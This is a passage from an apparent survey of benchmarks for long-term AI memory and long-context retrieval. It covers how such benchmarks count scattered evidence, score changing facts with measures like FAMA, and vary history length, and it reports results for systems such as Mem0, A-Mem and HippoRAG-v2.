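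Uddin and colleagues use three language models to check that each conversation expresses the intended event and adds no other personal information. The pipeline regenerates any conversation that fails even one model's check. People then review 5% of each simulated user's conversations and reject the whole batch if they find a single inconsistency. This sampling catches frequent errors better than rare ones. A three-month history has about 2,000 sessions, and if ten of them contained a stray event, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

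After generating the text, a designer can check each question by searching the text in two ways for events that count toward the answer. One search might use keywords and the other might have a model read every session, with a person judging each event they find. The overlap between the searches gives a rough estimate of how many events both missed. If one finds 20 qualifying events, the other finds 18, and 15 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. The searches found 23 different events between them, so about one is probably still missing. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same events, so they should work in different ways.

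Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this work in *Oolong*, a benchmark built around counting, by using short texts from ten classification datasets that already had labels, such as text messages marked as spam or not spam. They removed every example that two modest models both classified wrongly, which was at most 0.635% of any dataset. Small error rates matter because one wrong label can change many counts. If 0.5% of labels were wrong, a count over 200 messages would include at least one wrong label 63% of the time.

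OOLONG's other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had already recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand and checked them repeatedly, so a question about how many spells the players cast needed no new annotation.

### What UTILMEM found

Most of UTILMEM's 1,717 questions need evidence from three to seven sessions, in histories about as long as those of LongMemEval-S. To build the benchmark, Qing and colleagues started from students' chats with an AI tutor, Reddit posts about money and mental health, fitness questions, and company filings. They grouped this material into histories that could plausibly belong to one person, rejecting combinations with conflicting ages or circumstances, and used language models to turn most of it into conversations.

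In one UTILMEM question, the user asks for a study guide that covers a binary tree exercise, a dataset on kidney disease, a regression notebook, some neural network tuning and a text-generating network. Because the question names every part, a system can search for each one separately. The question about gym visits includes no such list. UTILMEM is therefore a better test of combining evidence than of discovering how much evidence there is.

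A model makes the distractors by reading each evidence session and proposing conversations that share five to ten keywords with it but have a different subject. For a question about a runner's training, one distractor describes a robot rover's 2.5-hour run. The paper calls these sessions "in-domain", but a person would see immediately that they are irrelevant. They mainly mislead searches that rely on wording, and are a weaker test of fine distinctions than the friend's ZIP code in MemOps.

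The effect on Mem0 was severe. When asked to summarise a student's coursework, it retrieved notes on a short story called *Equation of a Slime*, and the answer described the story. It retrieved notes about a board game when asked for a household cash plan, and the answering model declined to give financial advice.

For each question, Qwen3-235B wrote a reference answer from the evidence sessions alone, and this answer counts as 10 out of 10. The same model then answered from what each memory system retrieved, and two judges compared that answer with the reference. The table shows the scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and the share of answers with a clear loss of quality, meaning a score of 6 or lower out of 10.

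| System | Score (0–100) | Answers with a clear loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 59.3 | 49.2% |
| A-MEM | 56.0 | 54.4% |
| EverMemOS | 48.4 | 69.0% |
| MemOS | 47.5 | 69.9% |
| LangMem | 40.7 | 80.6% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 18.9 | 97.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.3 | 98.3% |

Ordinary retrieval of the original text beat every memory system, including MemOS, which had the best score on LifeBench. The choice among three embedding models changed retrieval's score by less than half a point. Systems that rewrite or condense the history lost details that the long answers needed. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of questions contributes to this result. They kept only questions whose answers got worse when they removed sessions, which favours questions with many details.

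Finding most of the evidence was often not enough. When ordinary retrieval found at least 80% of the evidence sessions, 53% of the answers about mental wellness and 29% of those about company filings still showed a clear loss. Some of these answers may have lacked one important session, since finding four out of five sessions counts as 80%.

Another experiment gave the model every evidence session and added distractors. With 40 distractors that shared the evidence's vocabulary, the scores of three Qwen models fell from 100 to between 47 and 57, and about two distractors were enough to lower the score by a quarter. This early drop is probably overstated because the starting score of 100 comes from a light paraphrase of the reference. Even without distractors, almost any newly written answer would lose some points for differing from the reference.

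The comparison between types of distractor is more reliable, because the model wrote a new answer in both cases. With ten distractors, those with shared vocabulary lowered scores by 8 to 19 points more than unrelated sessions did. With 40, the strongest model scored almost the same with either type.

### HMARS and questions that ordinary retrieval fails

In *HMARS*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for questions for which ordinary retrieval returns too little of the evidence. They split 29 documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens into 1,024-token chunks and had GPT-5.1 write questions and list the supporting passages. Each question needed at least four supporting chunks. They then ran an embedding search that returned as many chunks as the question had supporting chunks, and kept the question only if the search found half of them or fewer. The 195 remaining questions have 8.6 supporting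 chunks on average, of which the search found 34%.

This procedure selects questions on which ordinary retrieval fails, and it uses the same embedding model as the retrieval baseline. The baseline's low recall therefore results from how the questions were selected and does not show how well retrieval handles broad questions in general.

The team's own system, also called HMARS, divides a document into regions and has small models examine every region for each question. GPT-5.1 then answers from the pages these models select. The accuracy figures below are averages over the paper's five question categories, weighted by the number of questions in each.

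| What GPT-5.1 received | Supporting chunks included | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chunks of 1,000 tokens | 33% | 63% |
| 20 chunks of 1,000 tokens | 57% | 76% |
| 5 chunks of 4,000 tokens | 57% | 50% |
| Pages selected by HMARS | 99% | 79% |
| The whole document | 100% | 69% |

GPT-5.1 answered 76% of the questions correctly with 20 short chunks, although retrieval found only 57% of the supporting chunks. Raising recall to 99% gained about three points, or six questions. If every supporting chunk were needed, correct answers would have been rare at 57% recall, so many of the listed chunks are probably unnecessary, or the judge accepted incomplete answers. The prompt for writing questions specified only three to five facts, so some of the 8.6 chunks may repeat these facts or just surround them. The paper's example question has three supporting chunks, below the stated minimum of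 four. Li and colleagues did not check the counts by removing chunks to see whether the answers got worse, a test that UTILMEM's designers ran with sessions.

### Scattered evidence in agents' records

*Memoria-Bench* applies the same idea to complete records of agents doing research, writing software, and carrying out scientific and development tasks. These records can run to millions of tokens. The benchmark's questions require a system to combine events over time, connect several memories, or follow how something changed.

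All the questions are "anti-summarization" questions, meaning they depend on fine details and when they occurred. A memory system that reduces a day's work to "fixed the login bug" loses the number of attempts and which one first passed the tests. In *Memoria-Bench*, performance dropped substantially on long, noisy records, both for long-context models and for models with memory systems. Counting is also harder in these records because agents repeat themselves. An annotator has to decide whether a command that failed twice with the same error counts as one failed attempt or two.

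### Questions that need more evidence as the history grows

A question about one fact needs the same evidence however long the history is, but the evidence needed for a count can grow with the history. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) compared three tasks by how the evidence they need grows with length.

| Task | Evidence needed | If the number of items doubles |
|---|---|---|
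| Find one hidden statement | One passage | No change |
| OOLONG | Almost every item | Twice as many items |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Almost every pair of items | About four times as many pairs |

OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of items that meets some condition, and a list of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs. GPT-5 coped well with longer inputs when it had to find one statement, but it scored 44% on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens and 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs with only 32,000. A score for performance at 128,000 tokens would therefore mean little unless the type of task were also given.

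In the synthetic half of OOLONG, the input doesn't include the texts' labels, so the model has to work out each one. A question might ask how many messages are spam, which label is most common among one user's messages, or whether spam became more frequent after a certain date. Inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Most models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

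Supplying the correct label for each text raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most errors came from selecting the wrong items or adding them up incorrectly, rather than from mislabelling individual texts. Some models also reached their output limit before they finished reasoning, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens.

On the game transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it retrieved text with up to five steps of keyword search than when it read the whole transcript. A model that searches for spells by name can't easily confirm that it has found them all.

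*Recursive Language Models* proposes keeping the text in a programming environment, where the model writes code to divide it up, send each part to another model and combine the results. This raised GPT-5's score from 44% to 56% on OOLONG and from 0.1% to 58% on OOLONG-Pairs. Splitting the text can also add errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the OOLONG test with other models and found that DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%.

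In September 2026, *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues) tested GPT-5.6-sol on 50 OOLONG questions at 128,000 tokens, using several *harnesses*, which are programs that control a model's tools and context.

| Setup | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text directly | 64% | $0.69 |
| ReAct, with search tools | 70% | $0.75 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent | 74% | $2.08 |
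| Recursive language model | 78% | $3.70 |
| mini-swe-agent, a coding agent | 86% | $0.22 |

With 50 questions, the best score has a margin of error of about ten points. A coding agent can now do well on the synthetic questions, although *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still says frontier models have not saturated them.

OOLONG's regular structure helps explain the rise, because the same method, labelling each item and then counting, works at every length. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model to use the recursive setup on OOLONG inputs of 32,000 tokens, and the gains carried over to inputs of 256,000. Training on questions about one dataset also helped with questions about spam. To test more than this one method, a designer needs questions where what the system finds first determines where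 it should look next.

One task from Pham and colleagues scatters the evidence across about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 people. Exactly five meet every condition in the question, and many others meet all but one. An efficient system checks the rarest condition first, then examines only the people who remain. The best combination of model and harness found exactly the right five people in 66% of cases. Because the team planted a known number of matches, it can grade the full set automatically.

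### Scoring near misses and lucky guesses

Three common measures can disagree about the same answer. *Exact match* gives a point only for the correct answer, *partial credit* gives something for coming close, and *evidence recall* measures how much of the evidence the system retrieved. The table applies them to a user who went to the gym eight times in June. Partial credit follows OOLONG's rule for numerical answers, where the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error:

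score = 0.75^|correct answer − given answer|

| What the system does | Exact match | Partial credit | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all eight visits and answers 8 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Finds seven visits and answers 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Finds seven visits, counts a cancelled one, and answers 8 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Finds three visits, assumes two a week, and answers 8 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Finds all eight visits but answers 9 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |

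Exact match gives no credit for near misses, which is a problem especially for long lists. In the task with 160 people, a system that judged each person correctly 99.5% of the time, independently, would get the whole set right only 45% of the time. Exact match also rewards guessing when there are few possible answers. A guess between two months is right half the time, while a random ordering of four cities is right once in 24. Bertsch and colleagues calculate the score that random guessing would get on OOLONG, which provides a baseline for each result.

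OOLONG's partial credit for counts depends on the absolute error, so it is lenient when counts are small and strict when they are large. If the correct answer is always between 0 and 4, a system that always answers 2 earns at least 0.56 per question without reading anything. If the correct answer is 300, a system that answers 290 earns 0.06, despite being 3% off. For counts that vary widely, a score based on relative error would be fairer. For lists, OOLONG-Pairs uses *F1*, which combines the share of the correct items that the system lists with the share of its listed items that are correct. A system that returns 90 of 100 correct pairs and ten wrong ones gets an F1 of 0.9, but would get 0 under exact match.

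A refusal scores zero, like a wrong answer, but can have a different cause. On OOLONG at 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% but got 52.8% of those right. Across all questions, GPT-5 scored about 37% and GPT-5.2 about 17%, so GPT-5 ranks higher only if unanswered questions are counted.

Evidence recall shows where a system lost information, but a system can reach 100% by returning the whole history. Evidence recall is also hard to apply to memory systems that merge or delete notes, because they no longer have sessions to match against the evidence list. Qing and colleagues therefore measured it only for ordinary retrieval.

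Average recall can also hide incomplete sets. In the example where a system finds each of eight passages 90% of the time, average recall is 90%, but the system retrieves all eight for only 43% of questions. For counting questions, a benchmark should therefore report how often the system retrieved the complete set and how many tokens it returned.

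## Testing facts that change and memories that age

A history of 5,000 tokens can cover one afternoon or nine weeks. Over nine weeks, a user may change jobs, recover from an injury and mention dozens of new people and plans. New facts replace earlier ones, and temporary states end, often without anyone saying so. A memory system with limited storage also drops old material to make room for new.

### A job that changes twice

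Suppose a user tells an agent in January that they work as a hospital nurse. In April they mention their first week of managing a clinic, and in September they ask for help with the first lecture of their new teaching job at a college. Each fact about the user's job has a *validity interval*, the period during which it is true. For the clinic job, this runs from April to September. In November, these three messages can be used to test three different questions.

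| Question | Correct answer | Messages needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is my job? | College lecturer | September | Gives the clinic job, because the search missed September |
| What was my job in June? | Clinic manager | April and September | Gives the current job, because the system overwrote the old one |
| How has my work changed this year? | Nurse, then clinic manager, then lecturer | All three | Leaves out a job or reverses the order |

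The question about June needs two messages because the April message shows when the clinic job began and the September message shows that it had not ended by June. As with counting questions, each additional message a question requires is another the system can miss.

When a system misses the September message, it usually still finds the one from April, so it answers with the old job instead of saying that it doesn't know. Deleting old values prevents this error but makes the other two questions unanswerable. *PACMI* (2026), which presents a method for managing outdated memories, therefore recommends keeping them as historical records.

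The answer key also needs dates, because "clinic manager" is the right answer to the first question in June but not in November. *MemDerive* (2026) handles this by recalculating the correct answers as the history grows.

Older benchmarks do little to test how systems handle changing facts. Huang and colleagues point out that LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions ask for the current value, so they test only indirectly how a system handles contradictions. Uddin and colleagues counted the updates and deletions that affect each question and found none in LoCoMo and at most two in LongMemEval. In their own benchmark, Memora, the average is 2.7 per question for one-week histories and 14.8 for three-month histories.

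### Scoring answers that mix old and new facts

LongMemEval's marking instructions accept an answer that includes an old value, as long as it also gives the updated one. Uddin and colleagues object that this hides a system's reliance on outdated information. They propose Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), which uses two sets of yes-or-no criteria for each question. *Presence criteria* list the valid information the answer must include, and *absence criteria* list the outdated information it must leave out. Three judge models vote on each criterion.

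FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA))

λ = absence criteria / (presence criteria + absence criteria)

MPA is the share of presence criteria that the answer meets, and FAA is the share of absence criteria that it meets. The question about the user's current job has one presence criterion (the college job) and two absence criteria (the hospital and clinic jobs), so λ is 2/3.

| Answer | MPA | FAA | FAMA | LongMemEval's rule |
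|---|---|---|---|---|
| You teach at a college. | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| You teach at a college and manage a clinic. | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Probably correct |
| You teach at a college. You used to manage a clinic. | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.67 or 1 | Correct |
| You manage a clinic. | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Wrong |
| I don't know. | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

The third answer's score depends on whether the judges treat a correctly labelled past job as outdated information. The last two answers both score 0 because FAMA cannot go below zero, although telling a user the wrong job is usually worse than admitting ignorance. The penalty affects only answers that are at least partly right. A benchmark can avoid this problem by also reporting how many answers were current, outdated, otherwise wrong, or refusals.

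### Memora from one week to three months

Memora simulates ten professionals over a week, a month and three months. Their histories average 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions, respectively, so the density stays nearly constant at about 20 to 22 sessions a day. Updates and deletions make up about a third of all changes to the users' information.

The table gives FAMA scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for questions that ask a system to recall stored information, such as the current version of a project summary.

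| System | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 41.9 | 40.8 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| Nemori | 65.1 | 44.1 | 33.8 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.2, no memory system | 25.3 | 19.9 | 23.4 |

The memory systems lost most of their points between one week and one month. GPT-5.2 read only as much of the history as fit in its context window, so it is not a true full-context baseline.

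Outdated information also lowered the memory systems' scores more as time passed. Memora's three tasks (remembering, reasoning and recommending) have a combined maximum score of 300. FAMA deducted an average of 18.2 points from the memory systems' totals at one week and 29.5 at three months. For models without a memory system, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 because much of the history no longer fit in their context windows, so they had less outdated information to repeat. A small penalty can therefore mean that a system has lost both the old and the new facts.

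The penalty can change the ranking. At one month, MemoryOS (112.8 points) and A-Mem (112.0) included more of the required information than Nemori (105.4). After the penalty, Nemori led with 90.0, followed by MemoryOS with 84.4 and A-Mem with 82.5.

Outdated facts are only part of what makes Memora hard. For each task, Uddin and colleagues examined 25 errors from the best memory system. Failure to discard an old preference caused 16 of the errors in recommending, while incomplete retrieval caused 18 in remembering and all 25 in reasoning. Longer Memora histories contain more updates and more scattered evidence, so the decline over three months does not measure the effect of updates alone.

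The team later tested newer models on one of the ten simulated users and published the results in *When Memory Spans Months*, on the website of Genies, where some of them work. Over three months, the best score for remembering was 25.2, from Claude Fable 5. The post says even the strongest systems reach only the low 20s on this task, but that describes models without a memory system. A-Mem, a memory system, scored 40.8 in the original study.

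### States that lapse without a correction

A user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions that they have broken a leg. They never say they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer that they have. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios built around such implicit changes, placed in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

In some scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when the broken leg ends the cycling commute. Each scenario has three questions. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest existing model in the study, when it read the whole history.

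| Question | Same attribute | Knock-on change |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92.0% | 69.0% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Asks for help that depends on the new state | 71.0% | 55.0% |

The model usually identified a fact as outdated when asked whether it still held, but it rarely corrected a user who assumed the fact was still true. A benchmark with only direct questions would miss most of these failures.

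LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the direct questions, but in 56.1% of those cases it still answered incorrectly. The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. Its search found the corresponding old memory 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMEM, which compares each new session with older memories and labels those that no longer hold. CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, compared with 17.8% for LightMem. The same team designed the test and the system, so the size of the gain needs confirmation on other data.

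Some of the answer keys are also debatable. In one scenario, a user has grown used to life in Portland, then finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. In the answer key, this is evidence that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. Designers can reduce these disputes by having several people judge whether the old fact has lapsed, without showing them the intended answer. They should also give temporary states an end date, since someone who stops cycling because of a broken leg may start again once it heals.

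### A life written before the text

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) dated every fact by planning each user's life before generating any text. A program first produces a timeline of facts about a fictional person. Each fact has a validity interval, a volatility class (one of five, from permanent to ephemeral) and a source (a chat, a sent email or a received email). A language model then turns each event into a chat or email, and an automatic check confirms that the planned facts appear in it.

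A program then writes the questions and answers from the timeline, not from the generated text. As a further check, a model with access to the full text tried to answer 220 of the questions, and Spencer dropped the five it got wrong. These checks catch missing facts better than invented ones, which can still make the answer key wrong.

Spencer surveyed earlier benchmarks and found none with validity intervals, the periods during which each fact is true. The survey omits Memora, which provides much the same data by recording the user's information before and after every session.

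The long-term test covers six users for nine weeks each. At weeks 3, 6 and 9, each system answers 18 questions per user, and each checkpoint has its own answer key. Three runs give 324 answers per system at each checkpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes all the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judges them.

Spencer compared four memory systems:

- The *curated map* is a document of limited size. A language model keeps it up to date and removes material when it gets too long.
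- The *vector store* keeps every record and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question.
- The *graph* keeps people, things and the relations between them, and retrieves the parts connected to names in the question.
- The *layered system* combines the graph with dated event records and a short summary written by a language model.

The last two columns cover the three questions per user about the earliest weeks.

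| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 | Early material, week 3 | Early material, week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% | 96.3% | 72.2% |
| Vector store | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% | 99% over all weeks | 99% over all weeks |
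| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% | – | – |

The curated map beat the graph by about five points at week 3, but by week 9 the graph led by 12 points. A benchmark that stopped at three weeks would have ranked the map higher.

### Why the ranking changed

Spencer attributes the reversal to *eviction*, the removal of old material to make room for new. The curated map supplied about 1,180 tokens per question at every checkpoint, even as the history grew. With the map, 52 of 54 answers about the earliest weeks were correct at week 3, and 39 were correct at week 9. A model that read the full history answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the history still contained the answers.

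The vector store also got worse on early material, although it never deleted anything. Spencer attributes this to newer records about similar things ranking above the old ones.

Eviction explains the map's losses on early material better than it explains the change in ranking. Between weeks 3 and 9, the graph went from 17 correct answers behind the map to 39 ahead, a change of 56. Questions about the earliest weeks account for only 16 of that change. On all other questions, the map rose from 211 correct answers to 215, while the graph rose from 195 to 239.

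Spencer does not explain this rise. The full-history score also went up, by 6.5 points, so the later questions may have been easier, which would account for part of the graph's improvement.

The full history was only about 2,800 to 5,200 tokens long, less than a third of a LoCoMo conversation. The map had to evict material because its size limit was small even compared with this history. The nine weeks mattered because of the material that accumulated in them, and a designer could probably cause the same evictions by fitting as much material into two weeks.

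Giving the model the full history also remained a strong alternative, as ConvoMem's results at short lengths would predict. At week 9, the layered system led the full history 93.2% to 88.9% when Claude judged the answers, but the full history led 84.0% to 80.2% when DeepSeek v3.2 judged the same answers. The layered system's clearer advantage was that it read about half as many tokens per question.

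### How far six users can support the result

The graph's score relative to the map's rose by an average of 17.3 points between weeks 3 and 9. Because answers about the same user are related, Spencer treated each user as one observation when testing whether this gain could be due to chance. If neither system had a real advantage over time, each user's result would be equally likely to favour either one. With six users, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of results favouring one system or the other.

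With Claude as judge, the graph improved scores for five of the six users and made no difference for the sixth. Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so four of the 64 sign combinations are at least as extreme as the observed result (p = 0.063). With DeepSeek as judge, the graph improved scores for all six users, and only two combinations are that extreme (p = 0.031). This is the lowest p-value the test can produce with six users, whereas with ten the minimum would be 0.002. Adding users would therefore strengthen the evidence more than repeating the runs.

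The experiment also can't show which difference between the graph and the map matters, because it compares complete systems that write, store and retrieve information differently and use different numbers of tokens. All the answers come from one model, and users of the same type share a basic sequence of facts about work.

Spencer publishes the layered system as an open-source library, Veracium, and designed it after an earlier version failed on the benchmark's shorter test. Spencer settled the design before the six long-term users existed, so the system was not tuned on their histories. An independent test would still be more convincing.

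In the shorter test, systems correctly answered 79 of 81 questions about earlier values when the current record mentioned the old value in a sentence, and 72 of 81 when the store kept old and new versions as separate dated links. In another case, a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then overwrote it with a passing cold. A benchmark should therefore test whether updates keep lasting facts as well as whether they replace outdated ones.

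### What happens to updates in a very small memory

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested a much tighter limit. A model receives one session at a time and rewrites a note of at most 300 characters, about 50 words. It then answers the question from the note alone. The test uses the 78 knowledge-update questions from LongMemEval, and the model first receives only the evidence sessions, about two per question.

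| Model | Reading the sessions | Using its note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions with LongMemEval-S histories, which have about 48 sessions. With histories 24 times as long, accuracy fell from 68% (17 correct answers) to 28% (seven). Raising the note's length limit in proportion, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%, with four answers changing from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

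Patel concludes that a larger memory does not solve the problem, but tested only one small model on 25 questions. With so few questions, a score of 28% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The model also kept rewriting a single note, whereas MemStrata retrieves from a store. In Yadav's tests, MemStrata lost little accuracy on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions even at 1.5 million tokens.

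The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updates, either. Patel acknowledges that the added sessions contain no further changes to the facts being tested. Some of the errors are also ordinary losses of information. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, which could have happened just as easily if she had never moved. Testing unchanged facts with the same notes would show how much of the drop comes from updating.

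Patel's first attempt at the benchmark used direct updates, such as a user saying they had moved again and now lived in Atlanta. Frontier models that could read the history answered all of these questions correctly, so Patel switched to LongMemEval's less direct wording. Designers should therefore state some updates directly and others indirectly, and report the results for each separately.

### Asking about the same fact again and again

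Most benchmarks test each fact once, so they can't show whether a system that answers correctly in week 1 still does so later. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same fact repeatedly. (A 2026 paper by Deng and colleagues, on tracing errors in memory systems, has the same name.) The benchmark tracks 835 items for 20 simulated users. Of these, 635 are facts about the user, and 200 are used for questions with missing evidence or false premises.

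Long and colleagues vary three conditions:

- *Memory age* is the number of sessions since the fact first appeared, measured at eight checkpoints.
- *Question type* is the current state, an earlier state, or the trajectory of change.
- *Evidence condition* is whether the history supports the question, lacks the answer, or contradicts the question's premise.

The 13 configurations tested include models that read the whole history, ordinary retrieval and several kinds of memory system. The table compares their average accuracy at the first two checkpoints with their average at the last two.

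| System | Current, early → late | Earlier state, early → late | Trajectory, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2, graph-based retrieval | 69.7% → 45.4% | 67.6% → 50.9% | 33.0% → 13.4% |
| Mem-T, an agent that manages its memory | 58.9% → 40.4% | 59.8% → 47.3% | 47.2% → 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, full history | 68.8% → 32.7% | 66.2% → 44.2% | 49.0% → 6.7% |
| Mem0 | 50.1% → 31.5% | 37.5% → 29.7% | 9.6% → 8.2% |

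HippoRAG-v2 had the best late scores for current and earlier states, and Mem-T had the best for trajectories. Mem0's trajectory score hardly fell, but only because it was low from the start. Reports of forgetting should therefore include the early and late scores as well as the difference between them.

The choice of questions may explain some of the low trajectory scores. More than half of the 635 facts never change, yet each has a trajectory question, for which the right answer is presumably that nothing changed. In a separate sample of 40 trajectory questions about facts that did change, the systems averaged 33.8%. Their late scores on all trajectory questions were much lower, ranging from 4.8% to 19.8%, although the sample may include earlier checkpoints. The benchmark should report results for changed and unchanged facts separately.

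The evidence condition shows that refusing to answer and correcting a mistake are different abilities. Mem0 declined 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned, but correctly handled only 14.6% of questions with false premises. It mostly declined to answer those too. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash as the answering model raised the false-premise score to 59.8% with the same memory system, so a weak result on false premises can come from the answering model.

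### Whether the evidence was missing or unused

Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how systems use evidence, because the evidence behind wrong answers was retrievable about ten times as often as it was not. The original system answered 59 of 300 test questions correctly. For the 241 it got wrong, a simple embedding search reached the right session in 220 cases and failed to reach it in 21.

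The embedding search was separate from each memory system's own retrieval. It shows that the evidence could be found in the original history, but Mem0, for example, may not have stored the fact or passed it to the answering model. Some of the 220 failures could therefore still be failures of storage or retrieval. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the ratio depends on the retriever they chose.

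They also gave GPT-4o-mini the exact evidence for the questions that each system had failed in this way, and it answered 80% to 84% correctly. So most of the questions were answerable, and the systems had failed somewhere between the original session and the final answer. LightMem's results on STALE are more direct evidence that systems fail to use what they retrieve, because those results are based on LightMem's own search. To locate the failure, a benchmark should save what each system stored and retrieved, then check both for the required values and dates.

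### Separating age from change

A system can get a question wrong in week 9 because the fact is old, because the fact has changed, or because the history has grown. Benchmark designers can separate these causes by varying one at a time.

| What to compare | What to keep the same | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| A job that changed twice and one that never changed | Date of the last mention, length of the history | Updates |
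| A job last mentioned in week 1 and one last mentioned in week 8 | Number of changes, length of the history | Age |
| The same timeline with and without extra filler | Facts, dates and questions | Length |
| A direct and an indirect statement of the same change | Everything else | Wording |

The last mention of a fact matters because people repeat themselves. If the lecturer complains every week about marking essays, the history contains recent evidence of the current job even though the job change happened back in September. The answer key should record when each fact became true and every later passage that confirms it.

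## Lengthening the history while the evidence stays fixed

To measure the effect of length by itself, a designer keeps the question, its answer and its evidence the same and adds only irrelevant sessions. Each longer history should also contain the whole of the shorter one:

E ⊆ H₀ ⊂ H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ …

The shortest history, H₀, contains the full set of evidence sessions, E, and each longer history contains all the sessions in the shorter ones. Whatever made a question hard at one length is therefore still there at the next, so only the added sessions can explain a change in score. If the designer drew new filler sessions for each length, a confusing session could appear in one history and disappear from the next.

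Asking the same questions at every length also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a system answers 74% of 200 questions correctly with a short history and 68% with a long one, because 20 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The six-point drop has a margin of error of about five points. If the two lengths used different questions, as BEAM's do, the margin would be about nine points.

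The designer also needs a fixed rule for where the new sessions go. If they all come after the evidence, the evidence gets older, and a system with limited storage may have evicted it. If they go between the pieces of evidence, the pieces move further apart.

### VoxMem's nested histories

*VoxMem* has 799 questions about spoken conversations, where the answer can depend on the words, the speaker's voice, the tone or a background sound. Each question comes with four nested histories of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, or 2.5 to 20 minutes of audio. The shortest has about nine sessions and the longest about 66. New sessions are inserted throughout the history, and a model checks at every length that the added material hasn't created another possible answer.

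| Models | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary models, average | 40.1% | 36.5% | 33.0% |
| Ten open-weight models, average | 26.6% | 24.5% | 21.9% |

The proprietary models lost 7.1 points and the open-weight models 4.7, but both groups lost about 18% of their starting score. A benchmark should therefore report the actual scores, since points and percentages can suggest different answers about which group declined more. At 64,000 tokens, models kept about 70% of their 8,000-token accuracy on questions about words and 63% on questions about background sounds.

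*VoxMem* correctly attributes these drops to the growing history, but the history gains distractors as well as irrelevant filler. The four lengths include up to one, two, four and eight distractors written for the question, respectively, along with a growing number borrowed from other questions. The drop could therefore come from the extra length, the extra distractors or both. A second set of histories with the same number of distractors at every length would separate the two effects.

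### Memory systems with up to 400 added sessions

In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to agents that search a memory system. They began with only the evidence sessions for each LongMemEval question, then added up to 400 other sessions. In the densities below, the whole of each evidence session counts as evidence.

| Added sessions | Average tokens | Evidence density |
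|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,200 | 100% |
| 100 | 268,000 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 523,000 | 0.8% |
| 300 | 757,000 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1.03 million | 0.4% |

The average question has 1.2 evidence sessions, so most questions need only one. An agent can search the memory several times before answering, and each search is one *retrieval call*. Shao and colleagues report five measures:

- *Pass@B* is the share of runs that end in a correct answer after at most B retrieval calls. The main results use B = 2.
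- *P90R* is the 90th percentile of retrieval calls, meaning that at least 90% of runs used this many or fewer.
- *p_wrong* is the share of runs that stay within the budget but give a wrong answer.
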